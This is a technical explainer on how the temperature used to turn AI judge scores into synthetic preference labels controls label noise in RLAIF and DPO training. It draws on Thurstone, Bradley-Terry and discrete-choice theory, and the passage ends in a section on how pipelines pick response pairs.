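# How the Scale of AI Judge Scores Sets the Noise in Synthetic Preference Labels

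## From a judge's score to a preference label

Preference training adjusts a language model using labels that record which of two responses to a prompt is better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people provide these labels. Because human raters are slow and expensive, reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) uses a second AI model, called the judge, instead. Labels produced this way are called synthetic preference labels.

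A judge often scores each response, for example from 1 to 10, rather than naming a winner, and a formula converts the two scores into a preference label. The formula has one adjustable parameter, which sets how many points of difference count as a clear win. Depending on its value, the labels range from always favoring the higher-scoring response to picking one at random. Many pipelines leave this parameter at whatever value the code implies.

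### The pipeline

The process starts with a prompt and two responses to it, usually samples from the model in training. The judge returns a judge score for each. The score gap is the first score minus the second. A logistic function,

$$\sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

maps the gap, which can be any number, to a probability between 0 and 1 that the first response is the better one. From that probability the pipeline makes a label, and the labels train a policy, which is the field's word for a language model considered as a thing that picks responses.

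The older way to do the training goes through a reward model, a network that learns to give each response a single value. It rests on the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 proposal from the statistics of paired comparisons, in which the probability of preferring one item is the logistic function of a difference in latent values. Training the reward model means making this loss small on average over the pairs, where *r* is the value the network gives:

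$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\big(r(\text{chosen}) - r(\text{rejected})\big)$$

Reinforcement learning then pushes the policy towards responses of high value, with a penalty for drifting away from a reference model, normally the policy's own starting point:

$$\text{objective} = \text{average reward} - \lambda \cdot \mathrm{KL}(\text{policy} \,\|\, \text{reference})$$

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and λ is the KL coefficient. Without the KL penalty, the policy can drift toward responses that the reward model scores inaccurately, or produce only a few high-reward answers.

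Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to drop the reward model. Their method, DPO for short, trains the policy on the pairs directly:

$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,m(\text{chosen}) - m(\text{rejected})\,]\big)$$

*m* is the logarithm of the ratio of the policy's probability for a response to the reference model's probability for it, and β is the DPO coefficient. This is the Bradley-Terry loss with β·*m* in place of *r*.

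In direct RLAIF, as the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes it, the judge scores each response from 1 to 10 and that score is the reward, so no pairs are needed.

Pipelines that make pairs use the logistic function twice, first to turn the score gap into a label and then in the loss that learns from the label. Only the first use involves the judge's scores. The β in DPO is part of the second, so tuning it doesn't change how random the labels are.

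### What the temperature does

The conversion from scores to a probability is

$$P(\text{first preferred}) = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\text{gap}}{T}\right)$$

where *T* is the label temperature and its inverse, 1/*T*, is the slope. A higher *T* pulls the probability towards 0.5 and makes the labels more random.

A derivation in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) explains why the gap must be divided by something. Suppose that each contestant's performance is a fixed value plus random noise, that the noise follows a Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve) with scale *b*, and that the higher performance wins. The probability of winning is then σ(difference/*b*), so *T* can be read as the size of the noise, in points on the judge's scale. Normally distributed noise leads instead to the Thurstone model, which has a very similar curve.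 Sun and colleagues add that *b* can be absorbed into the values, so the scale cannot be recovered from a record of choices alone.

Take a judge that gives one response 8 and the other 6. The label probability depends on the slope, and also on the range that the judge's prompt happened to ask for:

| Scores | Gap | Slope (1/*T*) | *T* | P(first preferred) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 and 6 out of 10 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.88 |
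| 8 and 6 out of 10 | 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.73 |
| 8 and 6 out of 10 | 2 | 0.3 | 3.3 | 0.65 |
| 80 and 60 out of 100 | 20 | 1 | 1 | 0.999999998 |
| 0.8 and 0.6 out of 1 | 0.2 | 1 | 1 | 0.55 |

Code that computes the sigmoid of the raw score gap implicitly sets the temperature *T* to 1, in whatever units the judge uses. With a gap of 2 on a ten-point scale, the lower-scored response gets about one label in eight. On a hundred-point scale, the gap between the same two responses becomes 20, and the lower-scored one gets about one label in 500 million. On a scale from 0 to 1, the gap is 0.2, and it gets nearly half the labels. The pipeline would need *T* = 10 on the hundred-point scale to bring the higher-scored response's probability of getting the label back to 0.88.

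The table assumes that a judge moved to a wider range simply multiplies its scores, but a real judge may well not do this. It could give 85 and 78 where it used to give 8 and 6. Sood (2026), in *From Scores to Signs*, warns that small gaps on a 0–100 scale are hard to interpret and that the scales can drift across prompts, domains and versions of a judge.

Some pipelines avoid invented units by using the judge's own probabilities. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), which compares AI labels with human ones, gives the judge both responses and extracts the log-probabilities of its answering "1" or "2". A softmax turns these into a preference distribution. With two options, a softmax is the same as the logistic function of the difference, so the formula is unchanged, but the gap is now in log-odds. At *T* = 1, the formula returns the probabilities the judge assigned to the two answers. Those probabilities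 may be badly calibrated, but a two-point gap on a ten-point scale doesn't correspond to any probability until someone picks a *T*.

### Hard, sampled and soft labels

The pipeline can turn the probability into a label in three ways. A hard label is a 1 or a 0 and always marks the higher-scoring response as preferred. A sampled label is also a 1 or a 0, but it is drawn at random using the probability from the logistic function. A soft label is the probability itself, which the loss uses as its target.

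Suppose 1,000 pairs all have scores of 8 and 6, and the slope is 0.3. Hard labelling makes the higher-scored response the winner in all 1,000 pairs. Sampling makes it the winner in about 646 and the loser in about 354. Soft labelling gives every pair a target of 0.65. Hard labels do not depend on *T*, because no positive temperature changes which response has the higher score. As *T* falls towards zero, sampled and soft labels approach hard labels. Hard labelling needs a separate rule for ties, whereas the logistic function gives them 0.5.

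For a soft label *q*, the training loss is *q* times the loss if the first response had won, plus (1 − *q*) times the loss if the second had. *Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health* (Kim, Verma and colleagues, 2025) writes the DPO loss in this form. The same expression is the average loss over many sampled labels, so sampled and soft labels have the same expected loss, but sampling adds noise. For a single pair with a soft label of 0.65, the loss is lowest when the model's margin inside the logistic function reaches 0.6, which is the score gap of 2 times the slope of 0.3. With a hard label, the loss has no such minimum and keeps falling as the margin grows.

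Hard labels discard the margin between a judge's two scores. *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (Kargi and Salinas, 2026), which uses judge scores to estimate how people would rank language models, gives the example of a win by 8 to 2 counting as much as a win by 9 to 8. At a slope of 0.3, the soft labels for those two pairs would be 0.86 and 0.57. Sood argues that the discarded margin may not be worth much if it is mostly unstable or weakly calibrated.

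Soft labels don't have to come from a score gap. Kim and colleagues list three ways to get one from a judge: ask for a winner many times and average the answers, ask directly for a numerical preference, or read the log-probabilities as above. In their public health experiment, they asked the judge ten times per pair. Their companion paper, *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), introduces a method that penalizes confident training on uncertain pairs. The penalty vanishes when the labels are binary because the formula treats a binary label as ground truth, even for a pair the judge scored 8 to 7.

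### Temperature noise and constant flips

Temperature noise flips the labels of close pairs more often than those of lopsided ones. At *T* = 1, a draw goes against the higher score 27% of the time for a gap of one point, 12% for two, 2% for four, and about 0.25% for six. Sun and colleagues model imperfect annotators in the same way, with the probability of a correct label equal to σ(slope × difference). Annotations become random as the slope goes to zero and perfect as it grows without limit.

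Under a constant flip rate, every pair has the same chance of reversal, whatever the gap. That is the noise Kim and colleagues injected. They started from a preference probability *q* and replaced it with

$$q_\alpha = q\,(1-\alpha) + (1-q)\,\alpha,$$

where α is the chance of a flip. They trained at α = 0, 0.3 and 0.6.

One pair is not enough to tell the two kinds of noise apart. For scores of 8 and 6 at *T* = 1, *q* is 0.88. Flipping labels at a rate of 0.3 reduces this to 0.65, and so does a slope of 0.3 with no flips. For scores of 9 and 3, the slope of 0.3 gives 0.86, while constant flips give 0.70, the most they can give however large the score gap. Temperature noise therefore keeps the clearest pairs in a training set nearly clean, unlike constant flips.

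Results about one kind of noise therefore can't be assumed to hold for the other. Kim and colleagues found that ordinary DPO's win rate against the dataset's preferred responses dropped from 43.8% without flips to 36.2% at α = 0.3 and 27.0% at α = 0.6. At α = 0.6, more than half of the preferences are reversed. Temperature noise can't cause this, because at worst it makes each preference a coin flip.

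This experiment also has a units problem. Kim and colleagues computed the noise-free probabilities by applying the Bradley-Terry formula to rewards from the Eurus 7B reward model, and they mention no temperature for that step. The average rewards they report for their trained models range from about 400 to 924. If they used rewards on that scale without rescaling, nearly all the probabilities were probably close to 0 or 1 before any flipping, making the "soft" labels effectively hard.

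### Defaults in current practice

JudgeArena is an open-source library for evaluating language models with AI judges, and it has an explicit default. Its judge gives each answer a score from 0 to 10, and Lushtaku, Kargi and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeArena*, convert the two scores with

$$P(B \text{ preferred}) = \sigma\big(0.3\,(s_B - s_A)\big)$$

The library's 0.3 "sharpness factor" is a slope, so *T* is about 3.3 points. Equal scores give a label of 0.5, and 8 against 6 gives 0.65. The largest possible gap, 10 against 0, gives only 0.95. The library is for evaluating models, not training them, but it uses these probabilities as soft labels when it fits ratings to judged comparisons. The resulting ratings were closer to human ones than ratings fitted to hard labels from the same judge.

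The source of the 0.3 slope is not obvious. The library takes its judge design from *Tuning LLM Judge Design Decisions for 1/1000 of the Cost* (Salinas, Swelam and Hutter, 2025), which searched 4,480 judge configurations for the ones that agreed best with human choices at a low price. The search varied the judge model, the prompt, the output format and several other settings, and found that asking for a 0–10 score for each response worked better than the other formats tried, such as naming the winner or using a verbal scale. It did not vary the slope, and could hardly have chosen one, since agreement depends on which response wins and every positive slope picks the same winner. Kargi and Salinas fitted the slope to human votes and got values from 0.36 to 0.60 depending on the judge, though their score averages six criteria.

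Other pipelines have no slope because they never compute a probability. *Aligning Agents via Planning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) builds a set of preference pairs for testing reward models on the work of AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools. It also offers the procedure as a recipe for training data. Three judges score each attempt from 1 to 5, and the median becomes its score. Pairs with a gap of one point go into the set as hard comparisons and pairs with a gap of two or more as easy ones, but both get the same chosen and rejected labels, which in effect sets *T* to zero.

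A scale from 1 to 5 spans four points and a scale from 0 to 10 spans ten, so one point on the short scale corresponds to 2.5 on the long one if the judges use both evenly. JudgeArena's default formula would put such a pair at 0.68, where Wang and colleagues record a certain win. The comparison is a little unfair to them, because they send ties and serious disagreements between judges to a further review, discard what stays ambiguous, and keep a pair only if a separate judge, comparing the two attempts head to head, confirms the direction. The one-point pairs that survive should be a good deal cleaner than one-point gaps in general, including those from a pipeline that copied the scoring but skipped the checks.

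### Other things called temperature

A judge is a language model, so it has a decoding temperature, which controls how randomly it draws each word of its output. At 0, it always takes the most probable word. The label temperature is separate and acts on the gap between two scores after the judge has produced them.

The decoding temperature and *T* can each be zero when the other is not. *LLM Output Detectability and Task Performance Can be Jointly Optimized* (2026) describes a judge with a decoding temperature of 0.0 that grades responses from 0 to 9 for use in DPO training. The final score is the average of the ten possible grades, weighted by the probability the judge gives each one, so it can be fractional and separate candidates that would otherwise tie. This makes the scores steadier, but a pipeline that then sampled labels at a slope of 0.3 would still label the lower-scored response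 as preferred in 35% of pairs scored 8 and 6. Conversely, a judge at a decoding temperature of 1 can give the same response different scores on different runs, so even hard labels can vary. Salinas and colleagues tried decoding temperatures of 0, 0.01, 0.1 and 1.0 and found that higher values hurt the judge's performance. Their result is a reason to keep the decoding temperature low, but it doesn't help in choosing *T*.

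The vocabulary in the literature does not help. Kargi and Salinas call their slope a "temperature", so that raising it makes the labels less random, the reverse of the usual meaning. *SP^2DPO* (2026), a version of DPO that adjusts the coefficient pair by pair, uses "temperature" for the DPO coefficient. And nearly everyone writes β:

| Work | Symbol there | Equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Lushtaku and colleagues | β, "sharpness factor" | slope, 1/*T* |
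| Kargi and Salinas | β, "temperature" | slope, 1/*T* |
| Sun and colleagues | β, the annotator's ability | slope, 1/*T* |
| Rafailov and colleagues | β in the KL penalty | KL coefficient, λ |
| Rafailov and colleagues | β in the DPO loss | DPO coefficient, β |
| *SP^2DPO* | β, "temperature" | DPO coefficient, β |

A β of 0.3 in JudgeArena and a β of 0.3 in a DPO run have nothing to do with each other.

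The four main views about the scale are that it is only a unit of measurement, that labels should always follow the higher score, that labels should match how often people agree, and that training should use the scores directly, without pairs. The choice among them depends on how much information a label carries at each temperature, whether the label scale changes the trained policy, and whether one temperature works for all pairs and judges.

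## The view that the scale is only a unit of measurement

On this view, choosing a label temperature is like choosing between metres and feet. Doubling *T* produces a reward model whose values are half as large, and someone can double them again later. The argument comes from the theory of choice. Psychologists and economists have spent a century estimating how much people value things from choices that aren't always consistent, and they proved that choices alone cannot reveal the size of the noise. One difficulty is that they studied people, whose noise nobody had set in advance, whereas the designers of a labelling pipeline choose *T* themselves.

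### Thurstone's law

The psychologist Louis Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), wanted to measure qualities that have no physical unit, such as the excellence of a handwriting specimen. His raw material was inconsistency. Someone who compares the same two specimens on many occasions won't pick the same one every time, and Thurstone put this down to fluctuating impressions. Each specimen makes a slightly different impression on each occasion, scattered around a most common one. The position of the most common impression is the specimen's scale value, *S*. The standard deviation of the scatter is its "discriminal dispersion", *d*. His law is

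$$S_1 - S_2 = x_{12}\sqrt{d_1^2 + d_2^2 - 2\,r\,d_1 d_2}$$

Here *x*₁₂ is the observed proportion of choices converted into standard deviations on a normal curve. It is 0 if each specimen is chosen half the time and 0.67 if the first is chosen 75% of the time. The correlation *r* covers cases such as an observer in a generous mood overrating both specimens. The square root is the standard deviation of the difference between the two impressions, so the law measures the distance between specimens in multiples of the noise.

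To solve the equations, Thurstone had to hold *r* constant and make two arbitrary choices, setting one specimen's value to zero and its dispersion to one unit. With *n* specimens, that leaves 2*n* − 1 unknowns and *n*(*n* − 1)/2 observed proportions, so five specimens are enough, with nine unknowns and ten equations. No amount of comparing handwriting could determine the zero or the unit. Thurstone accepted this, calling the psychological scale "at best an artificial construct" and, in *The Measurement of Value*, describing the law's unit as "frankly subjective".

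He listed five cases of the law, each simpler than the one before. Case V, the simplest, has uncorrelated impressions and the same dispersion for every specimen. With that dispersion as the unit, the square root becomes √2:

$$S_1 - S_2 = 1.4142\,x_{12}$$

A specimen that wins 75% of the time is then 0.95 units better. Edward Thorndike, who had already scaled handwriting this way, used the standard deviation of the *difference* between impressions as his unit, so the same 75% corresponds to 0.67 units. Both numbers describe the same difference in handwriting.

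### From Gumbel noise to the logistic function

Economists adopted Thurstone's model and called it random utility. Each option has a fixed value plus a random term, and the chooser takes the option with the higher total. McFadden (1976), in *Quantal Choice Analysis*, points out that the same formula describes both one person whose tastes fluctuate and a population whose members have fixed but different tastes. Train, in *Discrete Choice Methods with Simulation*, applies the theory to choices ranging from shoppers picking a product to survey respondents picking a number from 1 to 5.

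Normal noise gives Thurstone's curve. To get the logistic one, let response *i* have judge score *s*ᵢ and add independent Gumbel noise of scale *T* to each score. The chance that a draw of the noise falls below *x* is

$$\Pr(\text{noise} \le x) = \exp\!\big(-e^{-x/T}\big)$$

Write *U*ᵢ for the score plus its noise, and let *t*ᵢ = exp(−*U*ᵢ/*T*), which is small when the total is large. Substituting into the formula above gives

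$$\Pr(t_i > t) = e^{-A_i t}, \qquad A_i = e^{s_i/T}$$

This is the distribution of a waiting time for an event that happens at rate *A*ᵢ. The response with the higher total is the one with the shorter wait, so the comparison is a race between two clocks. The first clock wins with probability

$$\int_0^\infty A_1 e^{-A_1 t}\, e^{-A_2 t}\,dt \;=\; \frac{A_1}{A_1+A_2} \;=\; \sigma\!\left(\frac{s_1-s_2}{T}\right)$$

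The integrand is the chance that the first clock goes off at time *t* while the second is still waiting.

The fraction in the middle is the Bradley-Terry model in the form Sun and colleagues trace to the 1952 paper, where each item has a positive strength and wins in proportion to it. The psychologist Duncan Luce reached the same fraction in 1959 without using a noise distribution. According to McFadden, Luce started from the axiom that the odds between two options stay the same when other options become available. McFadden adds that independent noise with one common distribution produces Luce's formula if and only if that distribution is the Gumbel. He calls it the Weibull, as do the University of Chicago lecture notes *Conditional Logit Models* (2023), though that name now usually refers to a different distribution. The "only if" depends on choices among three or more options. With pairs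 alone, some other noise distributions lead to the same logistic curve, so one cannot infer from pairwise labels that the noise behind them was Gumbel.

A pipeline that samples labels from σ(gap/*T*) produces the same distribution of labels as one that adds independent Gumbel noise of scale *T* to each of the judge's scores and then picks the higher one. This noise has a standard deviation of about 1.28 *T*, so JudgeArena's default of 3.3 points is equivalent to adding noise with a standard deviation of about 4.3 points to each score, when the judge's whole range is only ten points.

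### Why choices can't reveal the scale

Multiply every value, and *T* as well, by the same positive constant *c*:

$$\sigma\!\left(\frac{c\,s_1 - c\,s_2}{c\,T}\right) = \sigma\!\left(\frac{s_1-s_2}{T}\right)$$

The constant cancels for every pair, so any record of choices, however long, is as probable under the enlarged values and noise as under the original ones. Choices therefore identify only the value divided by *T*. Adding the same amount to every value also leaves the probabilities unchanged, because it drops out of the difference. SAS's *Identification and Specification*, a page of software documentation that follows Train's textbook, warns users that a choice model has no natural zero or unit.

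Econometricians sometimes describe the remedy as an assumption that the scale equals 1. Hess and Rose, in *Can scale and coefficient heterogeneity be separated in random coefficients models?*, object that this isn't really an assumption, because a model with scale α and taste coefficients β can estimate only the product αβ, and "α = 1" is another way of stating this. They were criticizing a group of studies that claimed to separate people with strong tastes from people who merely choose more consistently. Hess and Rose argue that the models in those studies fitted better because they allowed more flexible distributions, and that the two explanations still could not be separated.

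The result carries over directly to a reward model. Training pushes σ(*r*₁ − *r*₂), where *r* is the fitted reward, towards the label probability σ((*s*₁ − *s*₂)/*T*). With unlimited data and a network flexible enough to fit it, the two become equal. The logistic function never takes the same value twice, so what is inside must be equal too:

$$r_1 - r_2 = \frac{s_1-s_2}{T}, \qquad\text{hence}\qquad r = \frac{s}{T} + \text{constant}$$

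Sampled and soft labels both lead to this result because they have the same expected loss. If the training data only compare responses to the same prompt, the constant can differ between prompts.

Suppose a judge scores three responses to one prompt at 9, 7 and 4. With the lowest reward set to zero, the fitted rewards are:

| Judge score | *T* = 1 | *T* = 2 | *T* = 3.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 5.0 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
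| 7 | 3.0 | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The columns differ only in their unit. In each one, the gap between the top two responses is two-fifths of the gap between the top and bottom responses. Multiplying a column by its *T* converts it back to judge points.

This works for any positive *T*, but not for zero, because zero can't be a unit of measurement. Bierlaire's *Derivation of the logit model* shows that in the limit of zero noise, the option with the highest value is always chosen, and options tied for highest are chosen equally often. Hard labels are this limiting case, in which only the order of the scores matters. Someone who thinks of *T* as a unit can therefore be indifferent between 1 and 3.3 but still care whether the labels are hard.

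### The factor of 1.6

Economics students usually encounter this arbitrary unit when they fit the same data with both a probit model (based on the normal curve) and a logit model (based on the logistic curve). The logit coefficients are about 1.6 times as large, although both models predict nearly the same choices.

This happens because the two models fix the noise at different sizes. A probit sets the variance of the noise in the difference between two options to 1. A logit sets it to π²/3, or 3.29, which makes odds and probabilities easy to compute, according to notes from the University of Notre Dame. According to the same notes, fixing the scale some other way would change a model's coefficients but not its predicted probabilities. With bigger noise, a model needs bigger coefficients to produce the same choices, and the ratio of the standard deviations is √3.29, or 1.81.

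Matching the standard deviations of the logistic and normal curves gives a ratio of about 1.81, but the logistic has heavier tails, so the curves then differ in height at the center. *Binary Choice Models*, a set of lecture notes, matches the heights at zero instead. The density of the noise there is 1/√(2π), about 0.40, for the probit and 1/4 for the logit, a ratio of 1.6. The 1.6 figure is most accurate for close calls. An option that wins 60% of the time is ahead by 0.405 in logit units and 0.253 in probit units, a ratio of 1.60. The ratio rises to 1.70 at 88% and nearly 2 at 99%. *Discrete Choice and Limited Dependent Variables* puts the usual range at 1.6 to 1.8.

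The number 1.6 is also the approximate variance of the Gumbel noise on a single option (π²/6), which is easy to confuse with the other 1.6 but unrelated to it. SAS notes that this variance makes the coefficients larger than those of a model whose noise has a variance of 1 per option, by a factor equal to its square root, about 1.28.

### Fixing the unit by convention

Since the data cannot supply a unit, people agree on one. Thurstone used the dispersion of a single item. In image-quality research, where observers say which of two pictures looks better, a common unit is the gap at which 75% of them prefer the same one. Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk (2017), in *A practical guide and software for analysing pairwise comparison experiments*, call this unit a just-objectionable difference, which they get by setting the standard deviation of the noise in the difference to 1.4826. They chose 75% because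 it is midway between guessing and certainty.

The same two win rates look like this under the various conventions:

| Convention | What counts as 1 | Gap at 75% wins | Gap at 88% wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thorndike; probit | Standard deviation of the noise in the difference | 0.67 | 1.18 |
| Thurstone's Case V | Standard deviation of one item's noise | 0.95 | 1.67 |
| Just-objectionable difference | Gap at which 75% agree | 1.00 | 1.75 |
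| Bradley-Terry; logit | Gumbel scale of one item's noise | 1.10 | 2.00 |

Preference training uses the last row, mostly without comment. The Bradley-Terry loss contains σ(*r*₁ − *r*₂) with nothing dividing the difference, so it assumes that the noise has scale 1. Sun and colleagues state this assumption explicitly, as a standard logistic distribution for the difference between annotators' biases. Standard DPO makes the same assumption because it uses the same loss.

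Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026) state their choice of unit explicitly in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*. They learn reward functions for tasks such as setting pandemic lockdowns, dosing insulin and controlling traffic, and test their method on synthetic preferences generated from a known true reward. The true rewards differ greatly in size. One of the traffic rewards is the average speed of the vehicles, while the insulin rewards include a penalty of 10 trillion for the patient's death. At *T* = 1, label noise would have depended mostly on the scale chosen by whoever wrote the reward function.

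Their comparisons involve invented trajectories (courses of events), which the true reward function can't score directly. So they fit a stand-in reward to the true ranking of 500 recorded trajectories, then multiply it by the constant that makes the mean Bradley-Terry preference probability over those trajectories 0.9. This is presumably the probability of preferring the better trajectory in each pair, since averaging over both orders would always give 0.5. Multiplying the reward by a constant has the same effect as dividing *T* by it, so this is a rule for choosing *T*.

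Applied to judge scores, the rule would remove the problem of invented units, since *T* would stretch with the judge's scale. But the rule also makes *T* depend on the mix of pairs. Suppose half the gaps in a dataset are one point and half are four. A mean label probability of 0.9 then requires a *T* of about 0.71, which gives a one-point gap a label probability of 0.80. If every gap in the dataset is one point, *T* falls to 0.46, and a pair with the same scores as before gets 0.90. The 0.9 rule holds the average noise constant across datasets, which is what Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues wanted for their comparison, but it lets the label probability for a one-point gap vary from one dataset to another.

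They also didn't need to choose the exact number carefully, because they measure success by the rank correlation between the learned reward and the true one. Multiplying the learned reward by ten would leave that correlation unchanged. The 0.9 rule applies only to the labels they generated from a known reward. In the experiments where Gemini 3 supplied the preferences, they took a majority vote over three queries and set no temperature. They suggest that treating an AI's preferences as noiseless may be a strong alternative to Bradley-Terry, which researchers developed to model human behavior.

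### The engineer made the noise

The theorem applies to an observer who sees only choices. An economist studying commuters, for example, can't directly observe their values or the noise in their choices. But the engineer of a synthetic pipeline has the judge's scores and set *T*.

Bierlaire cautions that a scale can exist even though the data don't identify it, and that this matters once someone applies the model. In a teaching exercise from the Swiss university EPFL about choosing between the metro and a bicycle, changing the scale while holding the coefficients fixed changes the probability of each choice. A synthetic pipeline is much closer to this exercise than to the theorem, whose proof multiplies the values and the noise by the same factor. An engineer who raises *T* from 1 to 2 while the judge still scores the responses 8 and 6 does more than change the unit. Doing so multiplies only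 the noise, which lowers the probability that the label favors the higher-scored response from 0.88 to 0.73.

A defender of the view can accept that the labels and the fitted reward both change, since the reward only goes from *s* to *s*/2 and anyone who knows *T* can convert it back. Hess and Rose themselves allow that an analyst could separate scale from taste with some further measurement besides the choices, and the judge's scores are such a measurement. If two responses scored 8 and 6 and the soft label is 0.646, the log-odds are 0.6 and *T* must be 2/0.6, or 3.3 points. Sampled labels allow the same calculation, but it takes more pairs and has some statistical error. A dataset that keeps only "chosen" and "rejected" puts its users back in Thurstone's position because it lacks a column for the scores.

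*How Indecisiveness in Choice Behaviour affects the Magnitude of Parameter Estimates* describes an experiment that measured a person's noise in real units. One subject looked at two colored boxes on a screen, thousands of times, and clicked the one that looked redder. The experimenters had set the amount of red on a scale from 0 to 255, so they could estimate the noise on that scale. Most of their estimates are between about 4 and 7 units of red. These estimates describe one subject's perception, and another person's might be different.

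*T* in a synthetic pipeline doesn't describe the judge. Even a judge that returned 8 and 6 on every run would have 12% of its labels reversed at *T* = 1. This is the more serious half of the objection, because it makes it unclear what *T* is a unit of. Thurstone could defend his subjective unit because his law can be checked for internal consistency. The distance from A to B plus the distance from B to C should equal the distance from A to C, as estimated from separate comparisons of A and C. Real observers can fail this test, but labels sampled from a logistic function of the score gap always pass it, apart from sampling error. At *T* = 1, two gaps of one point give 73% each and the combined gap of two points gives 88%, as the model requires. The labels would also pass at any other *T*, even if the judge scored at random, so passing is no evidence that *T* was a sensible choice.

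The same fact also supports the view. Researchers who study human choice have to assume that the noise is roughly logistic. In a synthetic pipeline the noise is exactly logistic by design, so inferring *s*/*T* from label probabilities is better justified than it is with human choices.

### The conditions

Everything above assumes one constant *T*. Thurstone thought equal dispersions might do for "rather coarse scaling" but expected a version of his law with unequal ones to be more useful. *Equally Often Noticed Differences* gives an example with three specimens, A, B and C, whose dispersions grow by half at each step. The distance from B to C is one and a half times the distance from A to B, but observers prefer B to A and C to B equally often, 71% of the time. Anyone who assumed a single dispersion would therefore call the two distances equal.

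McFadden's example of a pony and two bicycles is a reason to expect some choices to be noisier than others. People differ widely in how much they like animals compared with machines, so a choice between a pony and a bicycle is noisy even when their average values are far apart. When the choice is between two bicycles that differ only in color, those differences in taste cancel, so the choice is less noisy. A pipeline that applies one formula to one judge's scores adds the same noise to every pair. But the judge's own inconsistency may vary from pair to pair, and datasets from different sources may not share a scale.

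The model must also be right in other respects. In the color experiment, each box was the redder one equally often, yet the subject chose box A about 60% of the time. The experimenters attributed this to a dominant left eye or an easier mouse movement. A formula that depends only on the gap cannot represent such a bias. The reward model must also be flexible enough to represent the judge's scores. If it isn't, the fitted reward is a compromise that may not shrink in proportion as *T* grows.

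The amount of data also matters. If all 30 observers prefer one image to another, the direct estimate of the distance between them is infinite. Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk say that the true distance cannot be determined from such data, and they add a prior that favors moderate distances. A very small *T* has the same effect on a pipeline that samples its labels, since pairs with quite different score gaps all get unanimous labels. Reward modelling also has few comparisons per response. Sun and colleagues contrast it with a public leaderboard where 130 language models had each played more than 26,000 matches on average. In a typical preference dataset, each response appears in only one comparison, so the reward model must estimate its value from what it has learned about other responses.

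Finally, treating *T* as a unit means that downstream settings that depend on the reward's scale must be converted when *T* changes. No conversion is necessary if the reward model is used only to pick the best of several responses, because dividing every reward by the same number doesn't change their order. Sun and colleagues argue more generally that a reward model needs only to get the order right. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, however, weighs the reward against the penalty, so a change in *T* is harmless only if the KL coefficient changes with it. Leaving the coefficient at its default changes how much the penalty counts relative to the reward.

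## The view that labels should follow the higher score every time

Zero is the one temperature that no change of unit can produce, and plenty of pipelines use it by training on hard labels.

The simplest argument for this view is that the pipeline already has the judge's ordering, and sampling labels can't correct the judge's mistakes because the noise depends only on the score gap and a random draw. Suppose a judge picks the better response in 75% of pairs with a gap of two points, so hard labels for those pairs are right 75% of the time. Sampling at *T* = 1 reverses 12% of them, correct and incorrect alike, which leaves 69% right. Sampling makes labels less accurate whenever the judge beats chance. This argument doesn't apply to soft labels, which involve no random draw.

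Hard labels use only the order of the scores, whereas soft labels need the size of the gap to be meaningful. Any strictly increasing transformation of the scores leaves the hard labels unchanged, even if it differs from prompt to prompt, as long as both responses in a pair answer the same prompt. For example, squaring scores of 9, 7 and 4 gives 81, 49 and 16. The order is the same, but the gap between the top two has grown from two-fifths of the total range to about half. No single *T* can undo that, because squaring stretches some gaps more than others. Rounding is not strictly increasing, so if a judge rounds 8.4 and 8.1 to 8, the order is lost and hard labelling can't choose between the two responses.

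### When the sign of a gap is worth more than its size

Judges may also be better at ordering responses than at measuring how much they differ, so the sign of a score gap may be more trustworthy than its size. According to Sood, judge scores drift, tend to bunch near the top of the scale, and tend to change with irrelevant features such as length.

Sood's evidence is a public sample of 480 responses, each scored by a cheap judge, GPT-4.1-nano, and by a stronger model, GPT-5, whose scores are treated as the truth. The two models' scores have a correlation of only 0.39. The cheap judge gave 61% of the responses exactly 0.85 on a scale from 0 to 1. Sood formed all 111,400 pairs in which GPT-5's scores differed. Where the cheap judge's scores also differed, both models gave the higher score to the same response in 73.6% of pairs. Where the cheap judge's scores tied, which response GPT-5 scored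 higher was close to a coin flip.

The contrast between 0.39 and 73.6% is smaller than it looks. If two sets of normally distributed scores have a correlation of 0.39, the signs of their gaps agree in about 63% of pairs:

$$\tfrac12 + \tfrac{1}{\pi}\arcsin(0.39) \approx 0.63$$

With ties counted as half right, Sood's figure is 64.1%, so most of the apparent advantage of signs comes from leaving out the ties, about 40% of the pairs. A training pipeline can leave out ties too, so 73.6% is a fair estimate of the accuracy it would get. But that figure is weak evidence that the ordering stays correct where the measurement fails.

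Most of those pairs also compare responses to different prompts, which preference training doesn't do. Only 49 pairs share a prompt, and each compares a baseline policy with one of three others. The judge gave both responses the same score in 23 of these pairs and ranked 22 of the remaining 26 correctly, or 84.6%. However, 18 of those 26 involve a policy called "unhelpful". The judge ranked all 18 correctly, but only four of the other eight.

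Sood doesn't recommend labeling by the sign of the score gap alone either. The proposed method estimates how often one model beats another by fitting a curve that turns each gap into a probability, so a wide gap counts for more than a narrow one.

### How pipelines pick their pairs

The standard recipe goes back to 2023. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *UltraFeedback*, collected four responses to each of about 64,000 prompts and had GPT-4 score them from 1 to 5 on four aspects, such as honesty and helpfulness. When they trained their own reward model, they kept the score gap as a margin *m* inside the loss:

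$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\big(r(\text{chosen}) - r(\text{rejected}) - m\big)$$

The value of *m* is scaled to lie between 0 and 1. When the gap between the judge's two scores is wider, the two rewards have to be further apart to give the same loss.

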